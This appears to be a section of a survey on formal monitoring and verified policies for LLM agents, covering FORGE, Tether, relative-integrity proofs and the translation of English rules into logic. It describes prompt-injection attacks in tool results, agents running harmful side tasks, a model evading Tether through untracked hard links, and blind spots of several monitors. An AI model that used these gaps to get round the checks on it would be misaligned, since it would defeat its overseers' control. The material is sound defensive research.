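- **Complete mediation:** FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

The guarantee follows almost immediately once these obligations are met, so the difficulty lies in meeting them. FORGE wraps two Python libraries for web requests and the functions that common agent frameworks use to call tools. Code that opens a network connection another way bypasses it. If a wrapped function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may also check an action before the graph is complete. A dependency missing from the graph can let a leak through, while an extra one can only cause more blocking.

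### FORGE on AgentDojo

FORGE records every message from a model as depending on the model's whole prompt, so alone it would have the same problem as the crude label rule. Palumbo and colleagues avoid this by checking where each argument of a call comes from. If the agent has read untrusted content and then tries to send an email, the recipient's address must appear in the user's request or in the operator's records. The monitor compares the address with sources that the attacker cannot write to, so it doesn't need to determine what influenced the model.

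Other rules require the user to have asked for the kind of action, such as a deletion, and to have authorised the specific target. A user who writes "delete my largest file" names no file, so the policy finds the largest one in the listing and checks that the agent chose the same file. A second rule was needed because an agent that reads the listing again after the deletion finds a new largest file, which the original rule would let it delete as well.

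Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with a whole-context policy based on FIDES, a labelling system that Costa and colleagues published in 2025. The FIDES policy blocks consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the context. They tested both policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, and each of the five rounds covered 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs under attack. In all the configurations below, the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

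| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, whole-context policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, argument policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The two FORGE policies are about equally secure, but the argument policy lets the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. It still lowers the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points. The attacks that still succeeded all worked through the agent's final answer, which recommended a business the attacker had named. These attacks involved no tool call for FORGE to intercept.

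AgentDojo's scoring gives slightly higher success rates for attackers under the two policies, 0.6% and 0.9%, because it counts some attempts that FORGE blocked as successes. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably follow fewer of the hidden instructions, but the drawback of the whole-context policy comes mostly from the policy itself, so a better model would not remove it.

Part of the argument policy also depends on interpreting language. A function has to determine from the user's English request whether the user asked for a deletion, and if it is wrong, the policy enforces the wrong thing. The policy also allowed an attacker's hotel booking in three runs without the repeated request, because it had no rule for the price limit and rating the user had specified. The recipient rule does not check the email's text, so it would allow an email containing a customer's order history to go to any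 supplier in the shop's records. The shop would need a separate rule about content.

### Tether: labels on files

A coding agent can read, change and send files with a single shell command, and FORGE's wrappers can inspect only the command. *Tether*, which Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in November 2026, deals with this by running each command and observing its effects before any of them become permanent.

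1. Tether gives the command a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. A proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
3. Tether translates the system calls into a short list of abstract actions.
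4. The monitor checks these actions against the policy. If it allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

There are 11 abstract actions. Six concern files (read, write, create, delete, copy and concatenate), four concern the network (send, receive, upload and download), and the last is gaining administrator rights. The monitor's state has three parts:

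S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

T, the context taint, is the label of everything the model has seen. P is the agent's privilege level, either User or Admin. The sensitivity map σ gives a label to each file and network address. The main updates, leaving out labels for file names and locations, are:

| Action | Change to the state |
| --- | --- |
| Read file r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| Write to file r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
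| Copy file r to file d | σ(d) becomes σ(r) |
| Upload file r | none |

T rises when an agent reads a secret file, because the contents enter the prompt, but not when it copies one, because the data goes from one file to another without entering the prompt. The agent can therefore move secret files without restricting everything it writes afterwards.

The paper's running example involves a confidential inventory, servers.csv, and a harmless status report, report.txt. The agent may upload public files to an outside site but must not send the inventory there. It proposes three commands:

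| Command | Label of report.txt beforehand | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload report.txt | Public | allow |
| Copy servers.csv over report.txt | Public | allow, and change the label to Sensitive |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | deny |

The first and third commands are identical, character for character, so a monitor that checks one command at a time has to treat them the same way.

A monitor with a log of past events can distinguish a copy of the inventory from a harmless report, but only if someone has described the route the data took. *Tether* compares data labels with Dogwood, a language from AWS for rules about earlier events. A Dogwood rule that catches one copy misses a chain of two copies, so each length needs its own rule. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k steps takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, which is 120 for three ways and four steps. A broader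 Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports. With labels, one rule is enough, because the label carries over to each copy.

### What is proved about Tether and what is tested

Tether's developers wrote the policy language in Lean and proved four properties that hold for every policy:

- Adding rules that allow an action cannot undo a denial by an existing rule.
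- If a policy requires another policy, nothing in the first can override a denial by the second.
- The order in which rules appear makes no difference.
- An action that the monitor denies leaves the state unchanged.

A policy can have all four properties and still allow a leak, so developers can also state invariants that a particular policy should guarantee. A language model then tries to prove each invariant in Lean or find a sequence of actions that violates it, and Lean checks the result. The policy in Tether's experiments has 24 rules, and the developers proved seven invariants for it. These invariants hold for action sequences of any length and from any initial state, though some depend on an assumption about the labels.

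One invariant is that secret data never enters the model's context. The labels in this policy are Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret, and T starts at Sensitive or below. Only reading a file or receiving network data can raise T, and the policy allows either only if the data's label is at most Sensitive. Joining two such labels gives another label that is at most Sensitive, so by induction no sequence of allowed actions can raise T to Secret. The other invariants cover leaks over the network, changes to protected system files, administrator rights, and lists of permitted and forbidden hosts.

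These proofs are all about abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether translates system calls into the right ones. If it overlooks a copy, the destination file keeps its old label and the monitor may allow an upload it should deny. The developers looked for such errors by fuzzing, which means testing a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Their fuzzer generates a random workflow of file operations and records the correct abstract actions for it. It also turns the workflow into a shell script, choosing at random among the many ways to copy or combine files in Linux. Tether runs the script and infers the actions. If the two sets of actions lead to different decisions or labels, the translation has a bug.

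The developers also had a language model try to get past the monitor in ten simulated tasks. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of fixes, it succeeded in none. This is good evidence that the obvious gaps are closed, but testing can't show that no gaps remain.

### How Tether performed

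The main experiments replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. In some runs, the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. For comparison, the developers tested Auto Mode, Claude Code's monitor, which uses a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) to review each command. "False alarms" are harmless runs that the monitor blocked.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | False alarms | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | False alarms |
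| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 100% (199 of 199) | 2.3% | 100% (145 of 145) | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked every attack. On LinuxArena, the language model with the same policy missed only two attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line shows only that a script will run.

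Two features of the experiment favour Tether. The developers refined the policy by testing successive versions on runs from the benchmarks, so its error rates will probably be higher on new tasks. The results also cover only runs in which every action ran in the foreground, was traceable by Tether, and could be represented by one of the 11 abstract actions.

Many runs were out of scope. According to the developers, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena can only be judged by understanding content, such as whether the agent made a malicious change to a program it is allowed to edit. They don't think any formal monitor could handle these. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and either block them or ask the user, but it can't track data through them. The paper does not make clear whether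 all four percentages refer to the same total. If they do, the perfect score applies to only about a third of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% in LinuxArena.

### The price of assuming the worst

System calls show which files a program opened and which it wrote to, but not what it did with the data in between. If a program reads file a and then writes file b, Tether assumes that data from a went into b, even if the program wrote only the date. Treating every possible flow as an actual one is called over-approximation. It causes false alarms, but without it the labels would miss real leaks.

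A typical case is a search for a word across the whole disk. The search program opens every file, including the secret ones, but prints only the lines that match. Tether must treat the model as having seen the secrets, and it blocks what follows. Such reads caused 17 of its 74 false alarms. Most of the others came from unrequested changes to protected files, which the developers think the monitor was right to stop.

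Real attacks are rare, so even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a monitor that catches every attack and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless runs will block about 50 harmless runs for every attack. Users who see that many mistaken warnings may well start approving everything.

Labels on the model's context create a more serious problem, because they can only become more restrictive. Once the shop's agent has opened a customer's file, even the notes it saves for tomorrow carry the label Customer, and any agent that reads those notes gets the label too. Security engineers call this label creep. Eventually almost everything is labeled secret, and the labels no longer help to separate sensitive data from the rest.

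Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in systems of several agents. They generated random tasks, usually with 20 tool calls, and made some of the calls introduce a sensitive label. They then measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under such a label. This share was lower when agents could communicate directly than when they had to pass messages through others, because every intermediary picks up the label. Using more agents also lowered it, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. The shop could apply this by having one agent handle customers and another write to suppliers.

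No arrangement prevented label creep completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification, the lowering of a label under controlled conditions. Their simulation contains no language model. It shows how labels spread by counting calls with a sensitive label, but it doesn't count failed tasks, so it can't show how much work would be lost.

Declassification weakens the guarantee again, because someone has to judge from the meaning of a summary whether it still reveals anything about the customer whose file it summarises. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable unless researchers find declassification rules that are both automatic and safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels that estimate how much information an output carries about a source. These would reduce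 false alarms, but the estimates can be wrong.

It is difficult to track data precisely enough to avoid both false alarms and missed influence. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on scenarios with known answers. In 140 of them, no data from the source reached the action in question, but FIDES raised an alarm in 94. In another 40, the data affected the outcome without being copied, as when an agent chooses which supplier to write to because of a customer's complaint. FIDES missed 23 of these. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, raised one false alarm in the 140 scenarios and missed three of the 40. However, in another 14 scenarios, built around sources with overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES did so in nine.

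### Which monitors preserve integrity

Trust labels are supposed to stop an attacker's text from making the agent do something it should not, but this goal is hard to define exactly. The definition cannot rule out all influence from untrusted text, because an agent that pays invoices must take the amount from the invoice, which a stranger may have written. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model reads instructions in untrusted content only as data and never obeys them.

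Suppose the task is to pay the invoice in an email. Dongol considers what happens if the agent obeys each of these invoices:

- An ordinary invoice. The reference would make the same payment.
- An invoice with a note to change the payee to someone else. This is acceptable under the definition, because the attacker could have put that name in the payee field and the reference would have paid it.
- An invoice with a note to make a second payment. This is a violation, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.
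- An invoice with a note to delete an email afterwards. This is also a violation, because the reference never deletes anything in this task.

The second case shows that the definition is meant to identify only the harm that obeying hidden instructions adds. The designer is responsible for fixing weaknesses in the plan itself.

For the formal version, let TE(τ) be the list of trusted inputs and effects in run τ, in the order they occur. Trusted inputs are things like the user's instructions, and effects are the tool calls that the monitor allows. Take any two runs τ₁ and τ₂ of the agent that have the same trusted inputs but different lists. The agent has relative integrity if the reference, starting from corresponding states, always has runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ with

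TE(ρ₁) = TE(τ₁) and TE(ρ₂) = TE(τ₂)

The reference may read different untrusted text in these runs. That is why the changed payee counts as acceptable.

Dongol proves that a simple kind of monitor guarantees this. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor revokes every tool that a hidden instruction could call, and no later input restores them. Before that read, the two agents behave identically because there is no hidden instruction to obey. Afterwards, if the model obeys one, the monitor denies the call and the monitor's state stays the same. The denied call adds nothing to the list, so the reference can match it by doing nothing, and the lists remain equal whatever the plan is. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves the corresponding theorem for confidentiality, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked both.

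Dongol also judged small model agents with common defences. "Confidentiality" here means that hidden instructions reveal nothing that the reference wouldn't also reveal.

| Defence | Confidentiality | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | yes | yes |
| Revoke tools later | no | no |
| List of permitted arguments | yes | no |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | no | no |
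| Two models, without tags | no | yes |
| Two models, with tags | yes | yes |
| User approves the next use of a tool | no | no |
| User approves the exact call | yes | yes |

If tools are revoked too late, the model may already have obeyed a hidden instruction. Approving a tool fails because the model, following a hidden instruction, can use up the approval that the user gave for something else. The shop's approvals avoid this because each covers one refund to one customer. The two-model rows show why CaMeL needs its tags. Without them, a planned message can carry stolen data even though the plan is unchanged.

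The theory assumes that each hidden instruction leads to a single tool call and that the attacker decides in advance when the model will obey. It also covers only agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. An ordinary agent loop has no such plan for a reference agent to follow, so the theorems don't apply to most of the agents described so far.

An agent can have both properties and still have a serious vulnerability. In another of Dongol's examples, a support agent has a model decide whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and an attacker finds a message that the model accepts for every customer. Confidentiality holds because the reference also reveals whether a guessed credential is right, and integrity holds because the reference also replies to customers with the right credential. Yet the attacker can open every account with that one message. Dongol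 defines a stronger property, relative robustness, that rules this out by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The fix, which the shop's identity rule already uses, is to have the model extract the credential from the email and an ordinary program compare it with the record.

Revoking tools at the first untrusted read also blocks legitimate work. An agent that pays invoices has to read an invoice before paying it, but reading it revokes the payment tool. The comparison with the reference does not show this loss, because the reference has the same monitor and can't pay either. Dongol's alternative for payments is a list of known billers, which lets the agent pay honest bills and stops payments to anyone else. It does not stop a hidden instruction from making the agent pay a listed biller twice.

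## Where the rules come from and how they go wrong

A monitor can have accurate records, a proof of its code, and a boundary that nothing bypasses, and still allow what the shop wanted to prevent if the policy it enforces is wrong. The log then shows no violations. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. It can be worse than having no monitor, because a clean log gives people a reason to stop looking for problems.

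Moon and Varshney list three ways a verified layer can fail to keep an agent safe: the proof can fail, an effect can bypass the layer, or the policy can differ from what people intended. No tool reports the third kind of failure, though Dafny reports the first. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), who built a policy-writing system called AutoCedar, explain why automated bug-finding helps so little here. A tool can recognise a memory error without knowing what the program is for, because the error crashes the program, but a payment the shop did not want looks the same as one it did.

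### One sentence, two rules

The shop's approval rule, "refunds over $200 need approval", has at least two reasonable readings. Suppose the agent pays customer c a refund of x dollars at step t, and D is the amount the customer has already received that day. The rule could be either of these:

Per refund: if x > 200, then a member of staff has approved this refund.

Per customer per day: if D + x > 200, then a member of staff has approved this refund.

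Now suppose customer 312 asks for two refunds on the same day, and no member of staff approves either.

| Time | Proposed refund | Per-refund rule | Daily rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | $150 | allow | allow (total $150) |
| 15:00 | $150 | allow | deny (total would be $300) |

The daily rule is stricter. D is never negative, so any single refund above $200 also takes the total above $200. Every run that obeys the daily rule therefore obeys the per-refund rule, but a run can obey the per-refund rule and still break the daily rule.

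A programmer could build a monitor for either rule and prove it correct. If the shop is worried about typing errors in large payments, it probably wants the per-refund rule. But if it is worried about a customer who talks the agent into one refund after another, the per-refund monitor will approve each payment no matter how large the total grows. The English sentence could mean either rule, and the manager who wrote it may never have considered two refunds in one day.

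### From possible losses to rules

Traditionally, an expert writes the formal rules. The expert has to know the logic and find out what the business wants, and doing this for hundreds of rules is slow.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose deriving rules from the harm to be prevented instead of from a written sentence. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use in aviation and for self-driving cars. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker involved, tells colleagues about the appointment in the notification email.

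The analysis goes through these steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the other people invited to events.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value prompt notice, so another loss is a late notification.
3. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, such as private details in an email.
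4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Turn each requirement into a formal rule about data flow or about the order of tool calls.

The privacy requirement becomes a data-flow rule. An event's details are private to its attendees, and no email may contain data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

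The data-flow rule is clever because it depends only on whether Bob is attending the appointment, which the calendar records. A filter for embarrassing content would have to detect that the appointment's title is sensitive.

A monitor needs labels on the tools and their data to enforce such rules. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol so that every tool declares what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A label can also be "unsure", and the monitor can then ask the user. Even a carefully derived rule will fail if a tool's supplier writes the wrong label.

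They described the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the people invited. They had not yet built a monitor that enforces the rules on a real agent.

For the shop, this analysis would start from a loss such as "money goes to people who are not owed it" and identify how that could happen. One obvious way is through many small refunds, so the analysis would probably raise the question of daily totals, which the English sentence leaves open. It still depends on someone thinking of the loss. Language models can help by listing possible hazards, which is tedious for people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool in which a model carries out the analysis under fixed structural checks and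 an engineer judges the results.

### Translating English into logic

Most companies already have written policies, and a language model can be used to translate them into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems from 2023. NL2LTL matches an instruction to one of a set of common patterns and produces the corresponding temporal formula. NL2Spec has the model ask the user when a requirement is ambiguous. In work of this kind, leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often differ in meaning from the original text. NL2Spec got 44.4% of its translations right without the user's help and 86.11% with it.

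Some checks on a formula don't depend on what the writer meant. A program can test whether any run could satisfy the formula and whether any run could violate it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's formulas were valid and 86.2% also passed both of these tests, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. More than half of all the system's outputs therefore passed every automatic check but had the wrong meaning.

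Newer models do much better. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct temporal formulas at random, added rewritten versions of many, and produced four English descriptions of each. Models then translated the 5,900 descriptions back into logic, and a program checked whether each result was equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 67.7% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 62.8%.

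Success fell as the formulas became more complex, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some of the formulas nest temporal operators nine deep, which no reasonable refund policy would do, so these scores probably understate how well the models would translate the shop's rules. However, the descriptions use placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of real events. When the researchers replaced these with instructions for a robot, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell to 48.4%, because the model also had to work out which formal proposition each phrase referred to.

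Bayat and colleagues then tried to build a controller for each correctly translated robot instruction that their software supported. Every controller they built satisfied its formula, but a controller built from a wrong formula would have satisfied that formula too.

The errors can be simple. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated most requirements almost perfectly but often reversed the if-then in one of them. For the shop, "only verified customers get refunds" should become "if refund, then verified". The reversed formula, "if verified, then refund", requires a refund for every verified customer and does not prevent refunds to unverified ones.

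### Translating whole policies for agents

A program translates the rules a second time, from Agent-C's rule language into first-order logic. It follows fixed definitions, so people only have to check this step once. The risky step is the first translation, when someone turns the company's English into the rule language. The gift-card rule went wrong at that step, which is why it accepted anybody's gift card.

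FORGE can use a language model for that earlier step, but Palumbo and colleagues say this translation carries no guarantee, since the model may omit a clause, distort a condition or add a rule the text does not support. They recommend checking the result for coverage and faithfulness before deployment. Coverage means that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement, and faithfulness means that each formal rule has a justification in the text. These checks would catch a forgotten requirement or an invented one. But the per-refund and daily readings of the shop's rule would both pass, because each represents the sentence and the sentence arguably justifies each.

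Translating written policies into formal rules is now cheap. For *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on agents at the operating-system level, an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies in 34 minutes. Each cost 2.8 cents, compared with an estimated $11 for a software engineer. All 607 compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. This shows that the rules are syntactically valid, but they could still forbid the wrong things.

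Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, also tested meaning, though less directly. In their pipeline, one model writes Cedar policies. Cedar's tools check these for invalid syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second model judges whether they match the original text. The original text was an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the calendar example, had produced it with GPT-5.2 and STPA but had written enforcement code for only 23 of the rules.

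Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar policies. Among runs in which Hong and colleagues' code had prevented every violation of its 23 rules, the Cedar policies still blocked 55.7% of the ordinary runs and 85.7% of the adversarial ones. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the automatic translation covers more of the policy than the 23 rules do.

The same numbers also fit a policy that is far too strict. Among ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the Cedar policies blocked between 94% and 100%, depending on the setup. A translation that banned all changes would have scored at least as well. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. Whether those blocks were right depends on what the hospital wants, and the experiment did not measure whether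 agents could still do their work.

### Fixing the target first

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, guards against policies that are too strict as well as those that are too permissive. Before it writes a policy, it builds a target from two kinds of statement. A floor describes requests that the policy must allow, so a policy that denied everything would fail it. A ceiling limits what the policy may allow. For the shop, a floor could be an $80 refund to a verified customer, and a ceiling could exclude refunds above $200 without approval.

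A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the target in small pieces, each traceable to a sentence in the requirements. If the requirements do not specify whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar requests clarification. It then locks the target, and a model writes policies until one passes Cedar's checks against it.

AutoCedar found a policy that met the formal target on all 221 tasks that came with one. In a separate test of how well it captured people's intent, its policy was equivalent to an independently prepared reference in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly.

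| Source | System or model | What it translated | Correct meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | its own system | sentences into temporal logic | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | descriptions of random formulas | 62.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | descriptions of random formulas | 67.7% |
| Bayat and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | instructions for a robot | 48.4% |
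| Vatsa and colleagues | direct generation | access requirements into Cedar | 66.0% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | AutoCedar | access requirements into Cedar | 89.0% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but none of the scores is close to what people usually mean by a guarantee.

One of AutoCedar's examples shows an error that no later check can detect. A musician wants band members to be able to download an unreleased album. If the vocabulary only gives each user a role, such as "band member", the rule admits members of any band. A better vocabulary links each album to its own band. Once the reviewer has approved the flawed vocabulary, the target and the policy will both use it, so they will match despite the error.

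### Translating the rule back

A common safeguard is to translate the formal rule back into English and compare it with the original. *VeriTrans* (Liu et al., 2026) automates this. One model call translates a requirement into logic, a second translates the logic back into English, and a program measures how similar the wording is to the original. On 2,100 logic puzzles for which the model received the permitted vocabulary, the formulas led a solver to the right verdict in 94.46% of cases. The verdict was only whether all the conditions could hold together, so a wrong formula could still lead to the right verdict.

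The researchers then kept only translations with a similarity of at least 75%, about two-thirds of the total. Accuracy among these was still around 94%, so the filter did not noticeably improve reliability. Comparing words is a crude test, since "needs approval" and "needs no approval" are nearly identical in wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a formula matches its description generally takes domain knowledge or a human.

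Bayat and colleagues use a better version, in which fixed grammatical rules, not a model, turn the formula back into English and the user has to confirm the result. This removes one source of error, but it can't reveal an ambiguity that remains in the English. The per-refund formula comes back as something like "whenever a refund exceeds $200, it has approval", and a manager who had daily totals in mind would agree to that.

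### VeriGuard: proving a policy before using it

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these safeguards and adds a proof. In the offline stage, before the agent runs, a language model receives a description of the agent and a safety request in English. It then writes a policy as a Python function, a list of the arguments the function needs, and formal constraints on the function's behaviour. For the shop, the arguments could be the refund amount, whether the customer is verified and whether staff have approved the refund.

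Three steps then refine the draft:

- **Validation.** The model lists ambiguities and hidden assumptions, and the user resolves them. This is where the question about daily totals ought to come up. If no user is available, another component picks the most plausible reading.
- **Testing.** The model writes test cases and revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
- **Verification.** Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

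The statement that Nagini has to prove has the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

It means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, C_post holds when p finishes. For the approval rule, C_pre could be that the amount is positive, and C_post could be that the function returns "allow" for an amount above 200 only if "approved" is true.

In the online stage, VeriGuard intercepts each action, fills in the function's arguments and runs the function. The weak point is the second step, where another language model extracts the arguments from the agent's prompt, output and other available context. If a customer falsely claims to have an approval and that model sets "approved" to true, the function allows the refund. The proof remains valid because it covers every combination of arguments, but it doesn't establish that the arguments are true.

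Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten scenarios. They compared it with a simpler guardrail in which a language model judges directly whether an action complies with the policy. Averaged over four kinds of attack, both reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero with all four models.

| Model | Attacks that succeed without defence | Tasks completed, simple guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
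| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage here is in usefulness, which the researchers attribute to stopping only the malicious part of what an agent does. It made no mistakes on one of two access-control benchmarks and was 95.1% to 97.2% accurate on the other, where most of its errors were needless refusals.

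The experiments provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, the generated policy alone cut successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A proof could still prevent failures on rare inputs missing from the benchmark.

The proof may well also miss the most important errors, because the model derives both the function and the constraints from the same request. If it misreads the approval rule as applying to each refund separately, it will probably make the same mistake in both, and Nagini will confirm that they match. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the constraints, which users have to check by hand.

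### Rules that restate the code and rules that do nothing

Moon and Varshney faced a similar problem when they had language models write the specification for PocketFlow. A model with access to the code may simply describe what the code does. Suppose the shop's code contains the earlier mistake of comparing dollars with cents, so that it requires approval only above $20,000. The model could then write the rule "refunds above $20,000 need approval", and the proof would succeed because the specification contains the same bug as the code.

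Their defence is an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property sees a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the code. A later step sees the code and builds the rest of the proof around the property, which it can't weaken. In the language of information theory, the property P carries no information about the implementation I beyond what is already in the permitted inputs R and the model's weights θ:

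MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

The condition on θ matters because PocketFlow is public. A model may have seen its code in training, and the barrier does not protect against that.

The specification then has to pass three gates:

- **Resolution.** Dafny can parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline strips the invariant down to almost nothing and empties the proofs. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification was not demanding anything.
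- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again, since a specification that accepts the mistake can't distinguish good models of the code from bad ones.

Every specification in the experiment passed all three gates, including one whose safety rule did nothing. That specification was for a workflow that looks up documents to answer questions, and none of the template's fields for recording effects matched what the workflow does. With the barrier, the model had no access to the code and used one of the fields to represent the workflow's own effect, so the rule constrained that effect. Without the barrier, the model detected the mismatch and never wrote to the field. The rule about the field's contents was then true because the field was always empty.

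The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the rule is "every entry in the refund list above $200 has an approval", but the code records its payments in a different list. The refund list stays empty, so the rule holds, as would any claim about every entry in an empty list. Dafny accepts the proof, even though the agent can pay refunds of any size without approval.

The gates missed this because they test the central part of the proof, not each safety rule separately. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field a rule depends on can become non-empty. This would catch the empty refund list but not a list that records only half the refunds.

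### What a proof about the policy adds

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that anyone who generates policies automatically must also formally verify that the policies enforce the intended constraints. The difficulty is that a proof connects two formal statements, so someone must first write the intended constraints as a formal statement.

Proofs about policies are still useful because a long list of rules and a short invariant are separate attempts to express the same intention. Suppose the shop has 24 rules about refunds, including the per-refund approval rule, and a manager adds the invariant "no customer receives more than $200 in a day without approval". An attempt to prove the invariant will fail, and a solver can produce the two $150 refunds as a counterexample. This shows that the rules and the invariant disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

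The invariants that Tether's developers proved about their policy serve this purpose. People can review a few short statements more easily than the rules and all their interactions. The benefit is greatest when different people write the rules and the invariants, or when the invariants come from a hazard analysis and the rules from a policy document. If one model writes both from the same sentence, agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the rules are correct.

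Someone could check the invariant against another specification, and that specification against a third, but each one raises the same question about intent. Eventually a person has to read a statement and decide whether it says what they want. Even careful people can disagree when making this judgment. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that two annotators sometimes disagreed about what type of rule a sentence expressed, with an agreement score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

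Designers can at least make the final judgement easier by asking managers about specific cases. Few managers can evaluate a formula, and many will approve an English paraphrase without noticing what it leaves out, but almost any manager can answer "If a customer gets $150 in the morning and asks for $150 in the afternoon, should someone approve the second refund?" A solver can generate such questions by searching for a case where two candidate rules give different answers.

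### Will better models close the gap?

There is good reason to be optimistic about models' ability to translate rules accurately. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which models without extended reasoning recovered a policy's exact meaning 45.8% of the time, while reasoning models did so 93.7% of the time. The Planetarium results showed a similarly large improvement in translation into planning problems. On simple rules with a clear vocabulary, a current model may already make fewer mistakes than a busy engineer.

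Better models should also be better at noticing what a policy leaves open. They could read years of the shop's refund decisions, find that staff always stopped customers who asked for several refunds in a day, and conclude that the rule applies to daily totals. New employees learn unwritten rules in much the same way.

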